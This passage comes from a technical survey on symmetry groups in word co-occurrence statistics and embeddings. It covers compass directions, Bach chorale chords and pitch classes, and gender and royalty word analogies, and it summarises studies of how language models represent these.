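English names the in-between directions by putting north or south first. Rotating each half of "northeast" a quarter turn clockwise gives "eastsouth", which isn't a word. Swapping north with south gives "southeast", and swapping east with west gives "northwest". The naming rule therefore has only four of the square's eight symmetries: the identity, the two swaps and the half turn that combines them. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, give Breton, Finnish and Estonian as languages that don't follow this rule.

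M* ignores word order, so if we count the halves of a hyphenated "north-east" separately, the compound adds to the north–east entry just as "east-north" would. The square remains if the four compounds raise their entries equally.

Place names are a more likely source of asymmetry. North and South Korea, the Carolinas and the Dakotas bring "north" and "south" together, and East and West Germany do the same for "east" and "west", but the two effects need not be equal. "The West" also has a political sense that has little to do with bearings, and West is a surname. These uses dilute the row for "west", which could break even the symmetry between east and west.

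Climate and culture also give each direction its own associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found ordinary words that correlate, at up to 0.45, with how far north or east a named place lies. But these associations, like the link between "December" and "gifts", needn't affect the table for the directions themselves.

Speakers of some languages use compass words much more often in everyday speech. Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian Aboriginal language that Cohn and Blackwell mention, has no words for left and right, and its speakers mainly use compass directions instead. Place names might make up a smaller share of the uses in such a language, which could make the counts more symmetric. Local winds or landmarks could have the opposite effect, so the uses would have to be counted to find out.

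### From a square to a rhombus

Suppose that all four neighbouring pairs appear together equally often, but that north–south differs from east–west.

| M* | north | east | south | west |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| north | c₀ | b | a₁ | b |
| east | b | c₀ | b | a₂ |
| south | a₁ | b | c₀ | b |
| west | b | a₂ | b | c₀ |

A quarter turn takes the north–south pair to the east–west pair, so it is no longer a symmetry unless a₁ = a₂. The two reflections that exchange the axes fail for the same reason, but the four symmetries of the naming rule remain.

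Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (c₀ − a₁, 0, a₁ − c₀, 0), so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue c₀ − a₁. Likewise, (0, 1, 0, −1) has eigenvalue c₀ − a₂. In a true square, the two eigenvalues must be equal because a quarter turn maps one pattern to the other. None of the four remaining symmetries maps one pattern to the other, and all the irreducible representations of this smaller group are one-dimensional. The group still predicts two axes at right angles, but not their relative lengths.

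For example, let c₀ = 1, b = 0.5, a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.2. The eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.8, which put north and south at ±0.55 on one axis and east and west at ±0.63 on the other. The four sides are still equal, so the square becomes a rhombus. Its shorter diagonal joins north and south, which appear together more often than east and west do. As with the seasons, a third axis bends the shape into a saddle.

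The usual tests would barely detect the change. Averaging this table over all eight symmetries of the square gives an R² of 0.96, or 0.73 without the diagonal entries. Shuffling the labels doesn't help much either, because four words can form only three different rings, so the correct one would rank first a third of the time by chance. Adding the four in-between directions raises the number of rings to 2,520.

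### Rotating the vocabulary

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether models could handle rotated compass directions. They made small grids of zeros containing a single 1, and labelled each grid with the direction in which the 1 lay. Each prompt contained twenty labelled grids, followed by a new one for the model to label. In the rotated versions, they rotated every label by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so "north" might mean the right-hand side throughout. In the random version, the labels had no consistent relation to one another.

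In a harder test, the examples came from one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the questions from another, such as south, west and southwest. Patel and Pavlick did the same with 367 colour names, rotating their red, green and blue values as points in three-dimensional space. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was correct.

| Test | Original | Rotated | Random |
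| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions, new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Directions missing from the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours missing from the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Guessing among the eight directions would score 13%, and the smaller GPT-2 models scored about the same. The scoring accepted part of the right answer, so "north" could be accepted when the answer was "northeast". Patel and Pavlick report that requiring an exact match lowered the scores but did not change the trends.

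Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the colour result to argue that GPT-3 doesn't work like a look-up table. Its training text is unlikely to have contained the rotated pairs, yet the model did as well with them as with the real ones. This is good evidence that the model used relations between colours, but not that colours have a rotational symmetry, because rotating even an irregular shape preserves the distances within it. Compass directions differ in that a quarter turn moves each of the eight labels to a position another label held.

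Even for directions, the harder test requires only part of the group. A model given the positions of "north" and "east" can place "south" and "west" if it encodes which words are opposites.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a more demanding test. Models read where three objects lay in terms of compass directions and had to give coordinates for all three. The prompt stated which way each direction pointed, sometimes with the compass altered. These are the scores when the models reasoned step by step:

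| Change to the compass | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 84% |
| North and south swapped | 71% | 95% |
| East and west swapped | 23% | 80% |
| Half turn | 9% | 91% |
| Quarter turn, one way | 24% | 38% |
| Quarter turn, the other way | 13% | 38% |

GPT-4 could state the altered directions perfectly when asked only for them, so its failures came from applying them. The paper suggests that the north–south swap was easier because some plotting software measures vertical position downwards from the top.

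Google's PaLM-2 did about as well under the four symmetries of the rhombus as with the normal compass, but much worse under quarter turns. GPT-4 did not show this pattern. The rhombus symmetries keep north–south vertical and change only the signs of coordinates, whereas a quarter turn also swaps the axes. That may be why PaLM-2 did better under the rhombus symmetries, though we can't tell from its scores how it represented the words.

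Early models that could read images had similar trouble. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multimodal Language Models Really Understand Direction?*, showed six of them letters on a grid and asked where one letter lay relative to another. When the answers used up, down, left and right, the best model scored 52%. When the question defined "up" as a compass direction, such as west, the models scored between 13% and 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The second task changed the vocabulary as well as the orientation, so rotation may not explain the whole drop.

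### Walking around a lake

Questions about compass directions can also show whether a model treats the directions alike. In the first version of their paper, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) wrote 5,760 questions from six templates. One question is where a lake is if you are walking south along its east shore (to the west). The questions use all eight directions, and turning every direction in a question by 45 degrees gives another question in the set. A model that respected this symmetry would be equally accurate whichever direction was the answer.

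The models of 2024 did not treat the compass directions symmetrically. In a test where each direction was the correct answer to 720 questions, one version of GPT-3.5 answered "north" 138 times when the answer was south, but "south" only ten times when the answer was north. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was west and never made the opposite mistake. Other models had the opposite bias, so English usage doesn't explain the bias in any simple way.

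In 2025, Cohn and Blackwell extended the test to 28 models. The best, OpenAI's o1, got 92% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 83% right when the answer was south-east but only 61% when it was north. Nearly all the models did better on the four main directions than on the in-between ones, which Cohn and Blackwell tentatively attribute to the compound names. The symmetry of the square is compatible with that gap, because it never swaps a main direction with an in-between one, but it is not compatible with differences between north and south.

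Most of o1's errors came from one template, about walking beside a road, on which it scored 55%. Cohn and Blackwell admit that the template's wording is ambiguous, because a model might take "in which direction is the road?" to mean which way the road runs. On the other templates, o1 was almost always right, so its answers to them can't be very asymmetric.

Perfect accuracy still doesn't show that a model uses one rule for every direction. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on about 78% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 100%. They then retrained it without any questions whose answer was one particular direction. It got 94% of the questions they had left out right, so it could give an answer it had never given in training.

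But a model trained without any questions that mentioned north-east or south-west got only 33% of the held-out questions right. It correctly answered half the questions about lakes, parks and roads, but none about the sea around an island. If it had already placed the missing words on the compass, a rule such as "the lake is opposite the shore" would have carried over to them, so the model seems to have needed practice with each word.

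### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how models embed the compass words, or how often each pair of them appears together in text. The closest study is *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a small Llama 3.2 model represents left and right, above and below, and in front and behind as pairs of opposite vectors. In layer 24, the vectors for left and right were 15 degrees from exactly opposite, those for above and below 63 degrees, and those for in front and behind 84 degrees. After projection onto three principal components, all three pairs came within about 12 degrees of opposite, so a plot of those components would hide most of the irregularity.

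In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) used compass words but examined the vectors for places. They trained a small GPT-2 model on random walks around square grids, written as place labels separated by NORTH, SOUTH, EAST or WEST. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read each place's coordinates from the model's vectors (R² of about 0.93). Random walks on a square grid favour no direction, so the training data have the square's symmetry. This model's vectors for the four direction words would be a useful control for the same words' vectors in a model trained on ordinary text.

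For ordinary text, the first step is to count how often the eight directions occur with one another in a large corpus, with and without place names. The resulting table has 36 independent entries. Symmetry under the square's group would reduce these to eight, and adding turns of 45 degrees would reduce them to five. The difference between the north–south and east–west entries would show how far the square has stretched into a rhombus.

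Researchers could average a model's activations for each compass word over sentences that use it as a direction, then look for a matrix that takes north to east, east to south and so on. The matrix must also preserve lengths and angles, because any four linearly independent vectors have some matrix that cycles them this way. It should also take northeast to southeast without further fitting. Names such as "north-northeast" would then help test whether the model represents a continuous circle or, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays, a few separate points.

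## Pitch classes and chords

Researchers have counted how often each pair of musical chords appears together, but they have not done this for compass words. They have also trained models on music before and after making it symmetric, which shows how symmetric the original music was. However, these chords come from scores and annotations rather than sentences.

### Notes, octaves and triads

The pitch of a note rises with the frequency of the vibration that produces it. Doubling the frequency raises the note by an octave, and the two notes sound so alike that musicians give them the same name. This likeness is called octave equivalence. Western music divides the octave into twelve equal steps, called semitones. If we ignore which octave a note is in, only twelve notes are left, the pitch classes:

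C = 0, C♯ = 1, D = 2, D♯ = 3, E = 4, F = 5, F♯ = 6, G = 7, G♯ = 8, A = 9, A♯ = 10, B = 11.

Pitch classes form a cycle, so C follows B. Transposition moves every note by the same number of semitones, as when a singer starts a song on a higher note. The twelve transpositions form the group Z₁₂, like the shifts of the months. Inversion turns a melody upside down, so that each step up becomes an equal step down. Each inversion sends pitch class x to n − x for a fixed n, and there are twelve inversions, one for each value of n. The transpositions and inversions together form a group of 24 elements, the same group as the shifts and reflections of the calendar.

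This group acts transitively on the pitch classes, but not freely. For example, the inversion that sends x to −x leaves both C and F♯ in place. Its action on triads, which are chords of three notes, is simpler. A major triad consists of a root and the notes four and seven semitones above it, so C major is {0, 4, 7}. A minor triad has the notes three and seven semitones above its root, so C minor is {0, 3, 7}. There are twelve triads of each type. A transposition changes the root but not the type, while an inversion always changes the type. Sending x to 7 − x, for instance, turns 0, 4, 7 into 7, 3, 0, which is C minor. Exactly one of the 24 elements takes any given triad to any other, so the action on triads is free and transitive, as the theorem about embeddings requires. (Musicians also use "inversion" for playing a chord with a different note at the bottom, which doesn't change its pitch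 classes.)

Transposition preserves more of what people hear than inversion does. *Symmetric Structure and Motivic Transformation in Melodies, Phrases, and Themes* (González-Espinoza, 2026) reports that listeners recognise a transposed melody at once but an inverted one poorly. It also finds that, in 852 keyboard pieces, composers who reuse a short motif favour transposing it by a fifth (seven semitones) or a fourth (five). This preference is compatible with transposition symmetry, which requires only that a move of seven semitones count the same whichever note it starts from.

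Notes have different roles within a piece. Most Western pieces are in a key, with one home note and a main scale of seven of the twelve pitch classes. *Quantum approaches to music cognition* (2017) describes an experiment in which Krumhansl and Kessler played musicians a short passage that established a key, then asked how well each of the twelve notes fitted it. Every note of the scale got a higher rating than every note outside it.

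A symmetry can therefore appear only when we pool music in many keys. The key is a latent variable, as the time of year is for the months. A piece in C major uses C, F and G major chords together, and the same piece in D uses D, G and A. If we transposed every piece to C before counting, the chords would no longer be interchangeable.

### Counting chords in Bach's chorales

Storan and colleagues reduced 371 chorales (four-part hymn settings) by Johann Sebastian Bach to a sequence of 24,374 chords, of which 78% were major or minor triads. They calculated M* from how often two triads fell within three chords of each other.

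The table for 24 triads has 300 independent entries, or 26 if it is symmetric under transposition. Of these 26, seven give the association between two major triads whose roots are zero to six semitones apart, seven do the same for two minor triads, and twelve are for a major triad and a minor one. Inversion turns a pair of major triads into a pair of minor triads with roots equally far apart, so symmetry under inversion makes the two sets of seven equal and leaves 19 independent entries. It does not reduce the number of mixed entries, because inverting a major–minor pair gives another pair with the same interval from major root to minor root.

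Averaging the table over all transpositions reproduced 83.0% of its variation (R²), and including the inversions lowered this only to 82.2%. None of the 2,000 random relabellings came close to 82.2%, and none of five alternative groupings of the entries matched it.

The second result is weaker evidence about inversion than it might seem, because it requires only that major triads co-occur with one another in the same way as minor triads do. Bach's chorales could meet this condition without containing any upside-down melodies, and people who can't hear an inversion could easily write music that meets it.

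Some of the remaining variation is probably noise. Two triads that each occurred 50 times in the chorales would fall within three chords of each other only about 0.6 times by chance. When Storan and colleagues used twelve chorales to predict the embeddings for a separate set, the table averaged over all 24 elements gave a cosine of 0.892 between predicted and actual positions. The unaveraged table needed about 50 chorales to do as well. With half of all the chorales, however, the unaveraged table predicted slightly better than the symmetric ones, so some departures from symmetry recur across sets of chorales.

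### Two circles and the circle of fifths

The embedding follows from the table in much the same way as for the months, except that there are now two sets of twelve. Place the major triad with root r at an angle of 30kr° on a circle of radius a. Place the minor triad with root s at an angle of 30ks° − θ on a circle of radius b with the same centre. If M* is symmetric under transposition, there is a choice of θ for which multiplying this pattern by M* leaves all the angles alone and changes only the two radii:

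a becomes αa + δb, and b becomes δa + βb.

Here α comes from the associations among major triads, β from those among minor triads, and δ from those between the two types. Inversion makes α equal to β. A pattern with a = b then keeps its shape and grows by a factor of α + δ, which is its eigenvalue λ. In the embedding, both circles have radius √(λ/12). Without inversion, the circles would generally differ in size. (The pattern with a = −b is also an eigenvector, with the smaller eigenvalue α − δ.)

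The angle θ depends on which minor triads each major triad appears with in the corpus, which the symmetry does not determine. C major shares two of its three notes with A minor and two with E minor. If C major appeared only with A minor, and the other major triads followed the same pattern, each minor triad in the plane k = 5 would coincide with a major one. If it appeared equally often with A minor and E minor, the minor triads would fall halfway between the major ones.

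The corpus also determines which value of k comes first. With k = 1, triads a semitone apart are neighbours on the circle. With k = 5, each semitone is a turn of 150°, so a fifth is a turn of 7 × 150° = 1,050°, which is the same as 30° backwards. The order around the circle is C, G, D, A, E, each a fifth above the last. Musicians call this the circle of fifths and have long used it to show which keys are closely related.

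For Bach's chords, α is larger for k = 5, the circle of fifths, than for k = 1 because triads a fifth apart appear together more than triads a semitone apart do. C and G major, for example, belong to several of the same keys, while C and C♯ major rarely appear together. The sum that gives α for k = 1 multiplies the association between triads a semitone apart by 2 × 0.87 and that between triads a fifth apart by 2 × −0.87. For k = 5, these two multipliers are swapped and all the others stay the same, so the stronger association gets the positive multiplier.

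The leading plane of the Bach embeddings matched this prediction closely. The average cosine between a chord's predicted and actual position was 0.98, compared with 0.40 when Storan and colleagues shuffled the chord names. The average was 0.94 in the second plane (k = 2) and 0.80 in the third (k = 3). Triads six semitones apart land on the same point when k = 2, and triads four semitones apart land on the same point when k = 3.

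They then examined ChordBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to fill in missing chords. They averaged its activations for each triad over all the chorales and compared the result with the same kind of prediction. The cosine was 0.91, compared with 0.29 after shuffling. The test is slightly less strict than it looks, because they chose layer 3 for its strong match with k = 5 and estimated the prediction's free quantities from the model's activations. But neither choice could have arranged 24 arbitrary points in the right order.

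Others had found the circle of fifths before anyone connected it to the symmetry of M*. *Chord Embeddings* (2021) reports a separate circle for each of four chord types in popular songs: major chords, minor chords and two types of seventh chord. *The Circle of Fifths as Latent Geometry in Bach’s Well-Tempered Clavier* describes an autoencoder that arranged pieces by key in a circle of fifths without labels. That collection is unusually well suited to producing the circle because Bach wrote it to cover all 24 major and minor keys.

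### Beethoven and the Beatles in every key

Because music is easy to transpose, researchers can make a corpus exactly symmetric and compare it with the original. In *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026) did this for the first movements of Beethoven's 32 piano sonatas and for the Beatles' songs. They reduced the chords to the 24 triads and trained a version of word2vec either on the original sequences or on copies in all twelve transpositions. To keep the amount of training similar, they gave the models trained on the originals twelve times as many passes through the data.

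To measure symmetry, they relabelled every chord in the embedding with its transposition and looked for the rotation or reflection that best matched the old arrangement to the new one. The alignment error is the mismatch that remains. They also transposed each chord's eight nearest neighbours and compared them with the eight nearest neighbours of the transposed chord. The overlap is the number of chords in both sets divided by the number in either set. The last column shows how often a chord's two nearest neighbours of the same type are the two chords a fifth away.

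| Music | Training data | Alignment error | Neighbour overlap | Fifths found (major / minor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beethoven | original keys | 0.464 | 0.609 | 98% / 77% |
| Beethoven | all transpositions | 0.074 | 0.875 | 100% / 100% |
| Beatles | original keys | 0.622 | 0.480 | 73% / 75% |
| Beatles | all transpositions | 0.180 | 0.792 | 100% / 96% |

Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues point out that the errors in the transposed versions are low partly because the training data are symmetric by construction. The errors still aren't zero, because training starts from random vectors and stops after a limited time, so even perfectly symmetric data give a somewhat irregular embedding. Part of the error for the original music must have the same cause.

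The rest comes from two effects of transposing the corpus. Transposition removes the real asymmetry in how the composers used chords. It also removes noise, because the model gets as many examples of F♯ major as of C major and so learns the rare chords better.

Models trained on the original keys keep most of the local structure. An overlap of 0.609 corresponds to about six shared neighbours out of eight, and 0.480 to about five. Chance would give fewer than three. The models also mostly keep the order of the circle of fifths, although the Beatles' minor chords are out of order in places. But they lose the regular overall shape that would let one rotation map every chord to its transposition.

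Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues found the same split in Beethoven's chord sequences. For each chord, they measured its distance in the embedding from the three chords before it and its distance from the likely key. They then transposed the sequence and measured again. With the model trained on the original keys, the curve of distances from the preceding chords kept nearly the same shape (a correlation of 0.925), but the curve of distances from the key changed a lot (0.321). Transposition therefore mostly preserves a chord's relation to its immediate context, but not its position relative to the key as a whole.

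Another of their controls supports using M*, which ignores order. Shuffling the chords within each sequence preserved the circle of fifths and most of the separation between keys, but mixing chords across sequences destroyed nearly all of this structure. The structure therefore depends mostly on which chords appear in the same sequence.

### Keys that composers use unequally

M* cancels differences in how often people use a word, but not in how often composers use a key. Suppose two chords occur only in pieces in one key, and occur independently of each other within those pieces. If that key accounts for a share p of the music, the chords appear together 1/p times as often as they would by chance. For a key that makes up a fifth of the corpus, this ratio is 5 and the entry in M* is 1.33. For a key that makes up a fiftieth, the ratio is 50 and the entry is 1.92. A pair of chords in a rarer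 key therefore gets a stronger association, even if it plays the same role in its key as the other pair does in the more common one.

Real chords belong to several keys at once, which reduces the effect, but the imbalance is large. *Heaps' Law and Vocabulary Richness in the History of Classical Music Harmony* (2021) found that G major, C major and D minor were the most common keys in a collection of classical pieces. Only 18 of the 24 keys occur in the chorales studied in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026).

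Composers may also write differently in different keys. A standard program for identifying the key of a piece compares it with one profile of note ratings for major keys and another for minor keys, each shifted to all twelve starting notes. But Quinn and White (2017) found in *Corpus-Derived Key Profiles Are Not Transpositionally Equivalent* that profiles calculated from a large body of music differ from key to key. Rom and Rosset (2023) identified 55 recurring patterns in Mozart's works, such as ways of opening an orchestral piece, in *Key-Specific Structure in Mozart's Music*, and found that ten were significantly associated with a particular key. They mention Mozart's perfect pitch as a possible reason.

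Those differences are real departures from transposition symmetry, so more music by the same composers would not average them out. In the chorales, they are small enough that R² is still about 0.8.

### Features linked by transposition in audio models

Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, looked for sets of features linked by transposition in MuQ and MusicFM, two models trained on recorded music. They made three copies of each recording, a semitone apart, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for each of the three pitch levels. The three autoencoders had to use features with the same numbers for the same moment of music. If feature 40 in the first autoencoder represented C major, feature 40 in the second would then tend to represent C♯ major.

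They next searched the first dictionary for the vector most similar to that C♯ major feature, and called this vector the successor of feature 40. (In practice they started from the middle dictionary and checked both directions.) Following successors sometimes led back to the starting feature after twelve steps. Both models had such rings for major chords and for minor chords. MuQ also had a ring whose features respond to the chord built on the fourth note of the current major scale, such as E♭ in a piece in B♭ major.

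MuQ's chord rings gave the correct chord root and type 79% of the time in a set of pop songs, with only a few labelled examples used to assign the chord names. The times of the chord changes were supplied. A simple classifier trained on labelled chords scored 81%.

The rings are weaker evidence of symmetry because the method builds in transposition. The autoencoders learned from shifted copies, and Lin and Xia acknowledge that the number twelve may be related to their choice of a semitone step. Still, the method didn't force every sequence of features to close into a ring. One long chain followed the melody up and down without returning to its start, as we would expect if it tracked a note's height rather than its pitch class. A closed ring also shows only that transposition acts on the features. To find out whether the geometry is symmetric, we would need to check whether the angle between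 two features depends only on the number of semitones between them.

Sound has a source of regularity that chord symbols lack. A note from most instruments contains its basic frequency f and also 2f, 3f, 4f and so on, called its harmonics. The note an octave higher contains 2f, 4f, 6f and so on, all of which are also in the lower note. *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch* (Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2019) measured which frequency bands tend to be loud together in recordings of single notes. The bands lay along a helix that made one turn per octave. The study used no trained music model, so the pattern must come from the recordings and the method of analysis.

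*Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) found similar helices in two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen. The researchers played each model 36 notes over three octaves on 92 instruments and scored how well the activations fitted a helix. In Jukebox, a Hammond organ scored 9.4, an ocarina 0.8 and random points about 0.4. Among artificial notes, combinations of frequencies an octave apart scored highest, at 7.7, while a pure tone with no harmonics scored 0.6. With a clean electric guitar sound, the helix turned twice per octave.

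Octave equivalence in these models therefore depends heavily on the physical make-up of the sound. This cannot explain any octave equivalence in a model that reads only text, because the written note name "C" has no harmonics.

### Pitch in models trained on text

The best evidence on text-trained models comes from similarity judgments. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of tones would sound. The 25 tones covered two octaves in semitone steps, and each prompt gave three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human listeners. The models' ratings fell as the tones moved apart but rose sharply at twelve semitones, reflecting octave equivalence.

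These answers provide little evidence about how models represent note names, because the prompts gave the tones as frequencies in hertz. A model can identify an octave from one number being twice the other, without having learned anything about how writers use "C" and "G". GPT-4's explanations of its ratings referred to octaves and frequency ratios.

Marjieh and colleagues also obtained a clear helix from GPT-3's ratings, but only after replacing each rating with the average for all pairs the same number of semitones apart. Storan and colleagues use the same averaging to make a table symmetric. The helix therefore reflects the average ratings and doesn't show whether GPT-3 treated C–G like F♯–C♯. We could check this by measuring how much the original ratings vary within each interval.

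No one seems to have studied how text-trained models arrange the note names themselves, and there are reasons to expect a worse result than for chord symbols. In lower-case text, the note A is the same string as the article "a". If one "a" in 10,000 were a note, an association 50 times stronger than chance would shrink to 1.005 times, and its entry in M* would fall from 1.92 to 0.005. May was an easier case because one in six uses of "may" refers to the month. Text8, the corpus that Storan and colleagues used for months, also strips out punctuation, which would turn "C♯" into "c". The raw counts for single letters are therefore almost useless, although a large model can use context to tell the note from the article, as Gemma did with May.

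Names of keys, such as "A-flat major", avoid most of this confusion. Researchers could count each as a single term, as Karkada and colleagues did with dates, and see whether the resulting table has the symmetry of Bach's chords. Names and pitch classes still don't match one to one, because the note between F and G is called F♯ or G♭ depending on the key. Programs that convert recorded notes into readable scores, such as those compared in *Pitch Spelling Jazz Lead Sheets, Solo Transcriptions, Classical Piano and Monophonic Scores* (2026), therefore estimate the key and the names together.

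Going up by fifths from C leads through G, D, A, E and B to F♯, and going down leads through F, B♭, E♭, A♭ and D♭ to G♭. On a piano F♯ and G♭ are the same key, so the two paths meet and the twelve pitch classes form a circle. In writing, F♯ major probably appears mostly with B major and other sharp keys, and G♭ major with D♭ major and other flat keys. If so, the names lie along a line instead of a circle, and moving every name up by a fifth would leave the last one with no position to move to.

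## Opposites, analogies and kinship

Few sets of words form cycles like the months or the pitch classes, but many words come in pairs. Nouns have singulars and plurals, verbs have present and past forms, and many adjectives have opposites. Swapping the members of a pair twice restores the original, so the swap and the identity form a group of two elements.

Words that differ in several attributes have a larger symmetry group. "Man", "woman", "king" and "queen" differ in gender and royalty. One swap exchanges "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen", and another exchanges "man" with "king" and "woman" with "queen". Together they exchange "man" with "queen" and "woman" with "king". With k such attributes, there are 2^k combinations of swaps, including the identity. If every combination of values has exactly one word, the group acts freely and transitively on the words, as the theorem about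 embeddings requires. Its irreducible representations are all one-dimensional, and each assigns +1 or −1 to each combination of swaps.

### Independent attributes

Word embeddings became famous for a related regularity. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", so the four words form a rough parallelogram. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived this from a simple model of text. Each word is a list of d binary attributes that independently influence its neighbours. The ratio R(x, y) of P(x, y) to P(x)P(y) is therefore a product with one factor per attribute. If an attribute's two values are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when x and y share a value and 1 − s when they don't, where s is the attribute's strength.

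For example, let s be 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. King and queen share only royalty, so R is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. King and man share only gender, so R is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. King and woman share neither, so R is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For each word paired with itself, R is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. The swaps leave this table unchanged, so the four patterns of +1s and −1s are its eigenvectors. M* and log R (the pointwise mutual information) have the same eigenvectors, because both depend only on R.

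| Pattern (man, woman, king, queen) | Eigenvalue in R | in M* | in log R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Royalty (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| Gender (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Product (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0 |

The royalty and gender patterns place the words at the corners of a rectangle. The product pattern, which multiplies the two attributes, bends the rectangle into a saddle. Taking the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, so this pattern disappears from log R and nearly disappears from M*. As a result, king − man + woman misses queen by 1.26 in an embedding built from R, by 0.36 in one built from M*, and not at all in one built from log R. For comparison, king and queen are about 0.9 apart along the gender axis in all three.

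Korchinski and colleagues found the same ranking of R and log R in Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. They added 0.01 to R before taking the logarithm because many pairs of words never appear together. Different treatment of such pairs may explain why pointwise mutual information did so badly in the earlier comparison by Karkada, Simon and colleagues.

### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

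In the model, parallelograms are robust to noise. When Korchinski and colleagues multiplied every entry of R by a random factor, typically as large as 2.7 or as small as 1/2.7, embeddings built from log R still completed analogies well. With all 2^d words present, the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to 2^d, and those of the noise only to 2^(d/2). Very high-dimensional embeddings do worse because they also include eigenvectors that contain only noise.

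Real vocabularies also lack words for most combinations of attributes. To imitate this, Korchinski and colleagues took a model with 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of its 4,096 words and added mild noise. This removed more than 97% of the table, but the analogies still worked well once the embedding had at least 12 dimensions. The swaps are no longer symmetries, because a swap sends a remaining word to a missing one 85% of the time.

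They also removed the direct evidence for an attribute by deleting the association between every pair of words that differ only in that attribute, such as king and queen or man and woman. Doing this for pairs in the Wikipedia analogies barely lowered accuracy. King and queen still differ in how often they appear with other gendered words, just as seasonal words preserve the circle of months when the co-occurrences between months are removed.

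### Symmetry, independence and constant offsets

Analogies involve three separate claims, so a successful analogy is not necessarily evidence of a symmetry. Swap symmetry means that exchanging the values of an attribute leaves M* unchanged. Independence means that the attributes' effects on R multiply. A constant offset means that woman − man is the same vector as queen − king.

Independence implies a constant offset in embeddings built from log R. The rows of log R for king and man differ only by the contribution of royalty, and so do the rows for queen and woman. Row by row, then, king − man + woman = queen. An eigenvector v with a non-zero eigenvalue λ satisfies

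v(x) = (1/λ) · Σ log R(x, y) v(y),

where the sum runs over all words y, so its entries obey the same equation as the rows. The proof doesn't use swap symmetry.

Swap symmetry doesn't imply a constant offset. Suppose we raise R from 0.4 to 0.8 for both king–woman and man–queen. Every swap still preserves the table, but the product pattern's eigenvalue in log R rises from 0 to 0.69 and gender's falls to 0.12, so the four words no longer form a parallelogram.

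A constant offset does not imply swap symmetry either. If man is at (0, 0), woman at (0, 1), king at (1, 0.5) and queen at (1, 1.5), the offset from male to female is (0, 1) in both pairs. But man and queen are 1.80 apart, while woman and king are only 1.12 apart. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so none can swap man with woman and king with queen at the same time.

The offset also differs from a swap as an operation. Adding (0, 1) to man gives woman, but adding it again gives (0, 2), not man. Adding a fixed vector is a translation, and repeating it never returns to the start. A swap needs a map that is its own inverse, such as a reflection:

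Ref(v) = v − 2 · ((v − c)·a / a·a) · a,

where a is a vector perpendicular to the mirror and c is a point on it. One mirror can exchange every pair only if all the differences are parallel to a and all the midpoints lie on the mirror. In the example, the midpoints are at heights 0.5 and 1, so the mirror that exchanges man and woman leaves king where it is.

### Mirrors in trained embeddings

In *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020) searched for such mirrors in existing word embeddings. They wanted a practical way to change an attribute such as a word's gender. An offset must be added for one gender and subtracted for the other, whereas the same reflection works in both directions. Words without the attribute, such as "person", should lie on the mirror and so remain unchanged.

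They counted an answer as correct only if it was the nearest word in the whole vocabulary. These are the results for word2vec:

| Method | Male–female | Singular–plural | Capital–country | Antonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mirror per attribute | 21% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| A separate mirror for each word | 42% | 22% | 58% | 29% |
| Offset, direction known | 63% | 4% | 64% | – |
| Offset, always added | 25% | 2% | 32% | – |

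The gender test used only 12 pairs, so its percentages are rough. The single mirror left almost all neutral words unchanged, but it seldom moved a gendered word to its partner. Separate mirrors did better by giving up the group structure. "Actor" and "actress" can have different mirrors, so reflecting twice may not return the original word.

The offsets also varied from pair to pair. The table shows results for the offset from the training pair that worked best on a separate set of words. Using the average offset instead lowered accuracy on gender from 63% to 13%, which could not happen if every pair had the same offset.

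Swap symmetry can hold even when no reflection in a single mirror performs the swap. In the four-word example, swapping gender flips the signs of both the gender and product coordinates. This is a reflection in one mirror only when the product coordinate is zero, as independence requires. A test of symmetry alone should therefore allow any length-preserving map that is its own inverse.

This freedom matters most for antonyms. Swapping every word with its opposite generates a group of only two elements, so a hundred antonym pairs form a hundred separate orbits. If M* has this symmetry, hot − cold is perpendicular to tall + short, but hot − cold and tall − short can point in unrelated directions.

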